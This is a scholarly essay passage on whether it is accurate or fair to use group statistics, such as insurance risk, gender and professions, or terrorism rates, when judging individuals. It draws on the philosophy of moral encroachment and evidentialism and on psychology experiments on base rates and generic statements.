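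People often refuse to use group statistics in judgements, even when the statistics are accurate and the trait is not rare. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, called such figures "forbidden base rates". They asked participants to judge an insurance executive who was deciding whether to sell home insurance in six towns. In three of the towns, fire or break-ins damaged 10 per cent of houses each year, and in the other three they damaged under 1 per cent. Some participants also learned that the high-risk towns were 85 per cent black and the low-risk towns 85 per cent white. Once the figures were linked to race, participants strongly committed to racial equality were the least willing to let the executive use them and the angriest at him if he did. In another experiment, egalitarians who had used such figures before learning of the link to race tried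 afterwards to reaffirm their fair-mindedness.

The executive in this scenario had damage figures for each town, and racial composition added nothing to them. Refusing to use the figures would have meant ignoring accurate information about houses because it was correlated with race. Expected losses in the high-risk towns were at least ten times as high, and the difference was also large in absolute terms, since one house in ten there had a claim every year.

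The philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler used these experiments in *On the Epistemic Costs of Implicit Bias* (2011) to argue that ignoring base rates makes a person's beliefs less accurate. People who reject racial stereotypes but live in a society shaped by race must either avoid information about how traits differ between groups, and make worse estimates, or take it in and spend mental effort controlling the associations that come with it. Gendler opens with the black historian John Hope Franklin, who in 1995 was hosting a dinner at his Washington club on the evening before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. She was wrong about Franklin even if most black people in the club were staff.

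One reply is that she also misjudged the evidence. Franklin remarked that all the club's attendants wore uniforms, and he was not wearing one. Katherine Puddifoot argued in *Dissolving the Epistemic/Ethical Dilemma over Implicit Bias* (2017) that even an accurate stereotype often makes people's judgements worse, because it distorts what they notice, remember and infer about the person in front of them. Alex Madva argued in *Virtue, Social Knowledge, and Implicit Bias* (2016) that knowing a statistic about a group is harmless if it comes to mind only when relevant, and that people can learn to control when it does, so they need not choose between ignorance and bias.

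Facts about a person can also make the group's rate irrelevant. Cao (2017), an article by the psychologist Jack Cao and two colleagues, gives the example of a charity that invites medical professionals to an event based only on whether they are doctors or nurses. Once someone knows that a woman is a doctor, the fact that most doctors are men has no bearing on whether she will be invited. Using it would be inaccurate and unfair. Terrorism investigators rarely have a fact that settles the matter, but when there is evidence that a man has no contact with any violent group, no weapon and no plan, knowing his religion or party adds very little.

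These replies don't entirely remove Gendler's dilemma. If an observer knows only a person's group, and the groups' rates differ, ignoring the difference makes the estimate less accurate. With attack rates, the loss of accuracy is tiny. Someone who gives every American the same annual probability of carrying out an attack, about 1 in 23 million on the 2006–2015 figures, is off by less than 1 in a million for any individual, Muslim or not.

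### How far a statistic reaches and how much evidence a belief needs

In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Jessie Munton argued that a belief in a true statistic can still be defective because of the assumptions that come with it about where else the statistic applies. A person may know the correct figure for one population and period but treat it as if it held for others, or as if it reflected something fixed about the group. Her argument applies to any statistic, but the consequences are worse when the statistic is about a demographic group.

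Nicaragua's high death rate from terrorism since 1970 comes mostly from the civil war of the 1980s, so anyone who used it to judge a Nicaraguan today would be applying an accurate average beyond the circumstances it describes. One could object that the fault Munton describes lies with the person who misuses the statistic, and that a careful person could always state the place and period it covers. That is possible, but the careful person could then infer little from it about a stranger from another place and time.

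Other philosophers think that a belief can lack justification even when the statistic does apply. Rima Basu argued in *Radical Moral Encroachment* (2019) that the amount of evidence a belief needs depends on its moral stakes, so a belief that could wrong someone needs more. On this view, a person who assumes that a black man in a restaurant is a waiter, because most of the black people there are, takes a moral risk and also lacks enough evidence for his belief. Renée Jorgensen Bolinger, in *The Rational Impermissibility of Accepting (Some) Racial Generalizations* (2020), emphasised that the errors fall repeatedly on the same people. For example, under the rule of searching in proportion to risk, each innocent member of Press's high-risk group would face nine times as many searches as an innocent person outside it, at every checkpoint and for life.

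The main opposing view, evidentialism, holds that whether a belief is justified depends only on the evidence for its truth. Georgi Gardiner defended it against moral encroachment in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* (2018). An evidentialist can agree that it is wrong to treat people with suspicion or contempt because of their group, and can condemn the attitudes that go with many such beliefs. But on this view, the evidence for a belief does not weaken because the belief is hurtful. If it did, two people with the same evidence about two different strangers could be justified in believing different things because a mistake would hurt one stranger more than the other. Gardiner argues that the moral faults lie in how a belief fits into a person's wider understanding, such as which statistics he seeks out and how he explains them.

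The disagreement matters most in practice for traits that most members of a group share, because the group's rate makes a belief about a member probable only for those traits. For terrorism, both sides reject the flat belief "this man is a terrorist", because a rate of 3 per million a year fails any standard of evidence, however low the moral stakes. They can still disagree about the estimate that he is more likely than others to be one. Many accounts of moral encroachment cover only outright beliefs, but Sarah Moss, in *Moral Encroachment* (2018), extended the view to probabilities, with racial profiling as her main example. An evidentialist would reply that the probability is whatever the evidence supports, and that fairness should govern what people do with it. The evidentialist position seems easier for an official with an accurate rate to follow, because he needs an estimate of the risk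 to judge what a search would prevent, and he can still decide that the search would be unfair.

### From a rare trait to a statement about everyone

Few people who fear a group have calculated its rate. In *The Original Sin of Cognition* (2017), the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie offered an explanation of how they reach a general belief from a handful of cases. She studied generics, which are general statements with no word such as "all" or "most". People accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", although fewer than 1 per cent of mosquitoes do, but they reject many generics that are true of a majority. They usually accept a generic only if the trait is common or characteristic, but a few cases are enough if the trait is striking and dangerous. Leslie argued that people generalize from a few cases when they see them as members of a kind with a shared nature, and assume that the other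 members are disposed to do the same.

Judging a whole group by a few dangerous members is useful with mosquitoes, since treating them all as possible carriers of disease does little harm. Leslie used this habit to explain prejudice, with the belief that Muslims are terrorists as a leading example. The attack rates fall far short of supporting that belief. At 0.9 plotters per million Muslims a year, terrorists are thousands of times rarer among Western Muslims than a trait that 1 per cent of a group has. The same habit leads people to conclude that "immigrants are murderers" or "conservatives are violent" after a widely reported attack. An extra attack should change an estimate of a group's rate very little. If American Muslims had carried out 18 attacks from 2006 to 2015 instead of 17, their rate would have been 0.64 per million a year instead of 0.61.

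In *Generic Statements Require Little Evidence for Acceptance but Have Powerful Implications*, Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman (2010) told people what proportion of an invented kind of animal had some trait. People often accepted a generic statement such as "lorches have purple feathers" when only 10 or 30 per cent of lorches had them, and accepted generic statements about dangerous traits more readily. But people who heard only the statement took it to mean that nearly all lorches had purple feathers. A speaker can therefore make a generic statement that seems reasonable from a few cases and leave the listener believing it of almost everyone. Stating the rate as a count, such as 22 people in 25 million, avoids this.

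Leslie's account of why the belief is easy to form does not by itself explain why people form it about some groups and not others. Most terrorists are men, and men are far more likely than women to be terrorists, yet few people conclude that men are terrorists. Leslie argues that people form the belief about groups they already treat as having a nature of their own, which makes it partly an effect of existing prejudice.

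### Experiments on judging individuals

Cao and the psychologist Mahzarin Banaji tested how people use group statistics when judging individuals, in *The base rate principle and the fairness principle in social judgment* (2016). They told 574 people that one of two people, Jonathan and Elizabeth, was a doctor and the other a nurse. The base rate favours Jonathan as the doctor, since more doctors are men. The "fairness principle" treats the two as equally likely to be the doctor. Participants stated their view on a rating scale and then took an Implicit Association Test, which compares how quickly people sort words when Jonathan is paired with "doctor" and Elizabeth with "nurse" and when the pairs are reversed. A score of zero is neutral, and negative scores favour Jonathan as the doctor.

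Most participants chose the fair answer on the rating scale. On the test, the average score was −0.43, and the overwhelming majority leaned towards Jonathan. The researchers then told some participants that Jonathan was the doctor, told others that Elizabeth was, and gave a control group irrelevant facts about holidays.

| Facts given | Test score before, all participants | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
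| Irrelevant | −0.43 | −0.30 |
| Jonathan is the doctor | −0.43 | −0.43 |
| Elizabeth is the doctor | −0.43 | −0.20 |

Everyone who learned the professions could state them correctly, but those who had learned that Elizabeth was the doctor still associated Jonathan with the job. A second experiment, in which 808 people learned about a scientist and an artist named Richard and Jennifer, had a similar result. In the fourth experiment, both people were men and test scores did follow the facts, so gender was the cause of the earlier results.

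Cao and Banaji describe these implicit beliefs as relatively impervious to facts that contradict a stereotype, but in their experiments, learning that Elizabeth was the doctor moved the scores further towards neutral than the control facts did. In the second experiment, the average ended at −0.05, very close to zero. Psychologists also disagree about whether the test measures beliefs or only how familiar a pairing is. It is safer to conclude that a group association can persist after someone knows the truth about a person, which is a reason for officials to rely more on written evidence than on impressions.

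Participants also condemned other people for using base rates. Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018), in *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, told 199 people that a man and a woman had each performed surgery. When asked which was more likely to be a doctor, 93 per cent said that both were equally likely. They then rated another person's statement that the man was more likely to be a doctor. This is the Bayesian answer, because more doctors are men and some nurses perform minor surgery. On scales from 1 to 7 for how fair, just, accurate and intelligent the statement was, the average rating was 2.28. In another study, 402 people could give some of a 30-cent payment to the person who had chosen the man or to someone who had called the two equally likely. The person who had chosen the man received 4 cents on average, with 65 per cent giving nothing, and the other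 person received 10 cents.

The condemnation was specific to the profession. When the researchers replaced the doctor with a butcher, a firefighter or a construction worker, at least a third of participants agreed that the man was more likely to have the job, and ratings of the person who said so were close to neutral. Another group of participants estimated the probabilities themselves after learning about only the man or only the woman, and they gave the man the higher probability, as Bayes' theorem requires. Cao and colleagues suggest that people attend to different base rates when they make a judgement and when they criticise someone else's.

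Participants in these experiments knew that one of the two people was the doctor, so the rarity of doctors did not matter. Similarly, if someone knew that exactly one of two strangers was a terrorist, and one stranger came from a group with 16 times the rate of the other's, the probability that this stranger was the terrorist would be 16 / 17, or 94 per cent. In ordinary life nobody has that knowledge, and almost always neither stranger is a terrorist. Intuitions from these experiments are therefore a poor guide to judging strangers in ordinary life.

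The rarity of attacks matters again when investigators compare two people from different groups. Suppose members of group G attack at a rate of 0.6 per million a year and members of group H at 0.04 per million, and investigators find the same evidence against one member of each. How likely each person is to be an attacker then depends on the strength of the evidence, as measured by its likelihood ratio.

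| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Probability for the member of G | Probability for the member of H |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 0.004% |
| 1 million | 38% | 4% |
| 1 billion | 99.8% | 98% |

Both people are almost certainly innocent if the evidence is weak and almost certainly guilty if it is very strong. Group membership makes a large difference to the probability of guilt only when the evidence falls between those extremes. Even then it need not change the decision, because a 4 per cent chance that someone is preparing an attack is ample reason for an inquiry. The two rates also substitute for facts that investigators don't yet have. Once they learn each suspect's age, record, contacts and movements, they can replace the rate for G or H with one for people like him, and the gap between the two suspects may grow, shrink or reverse.
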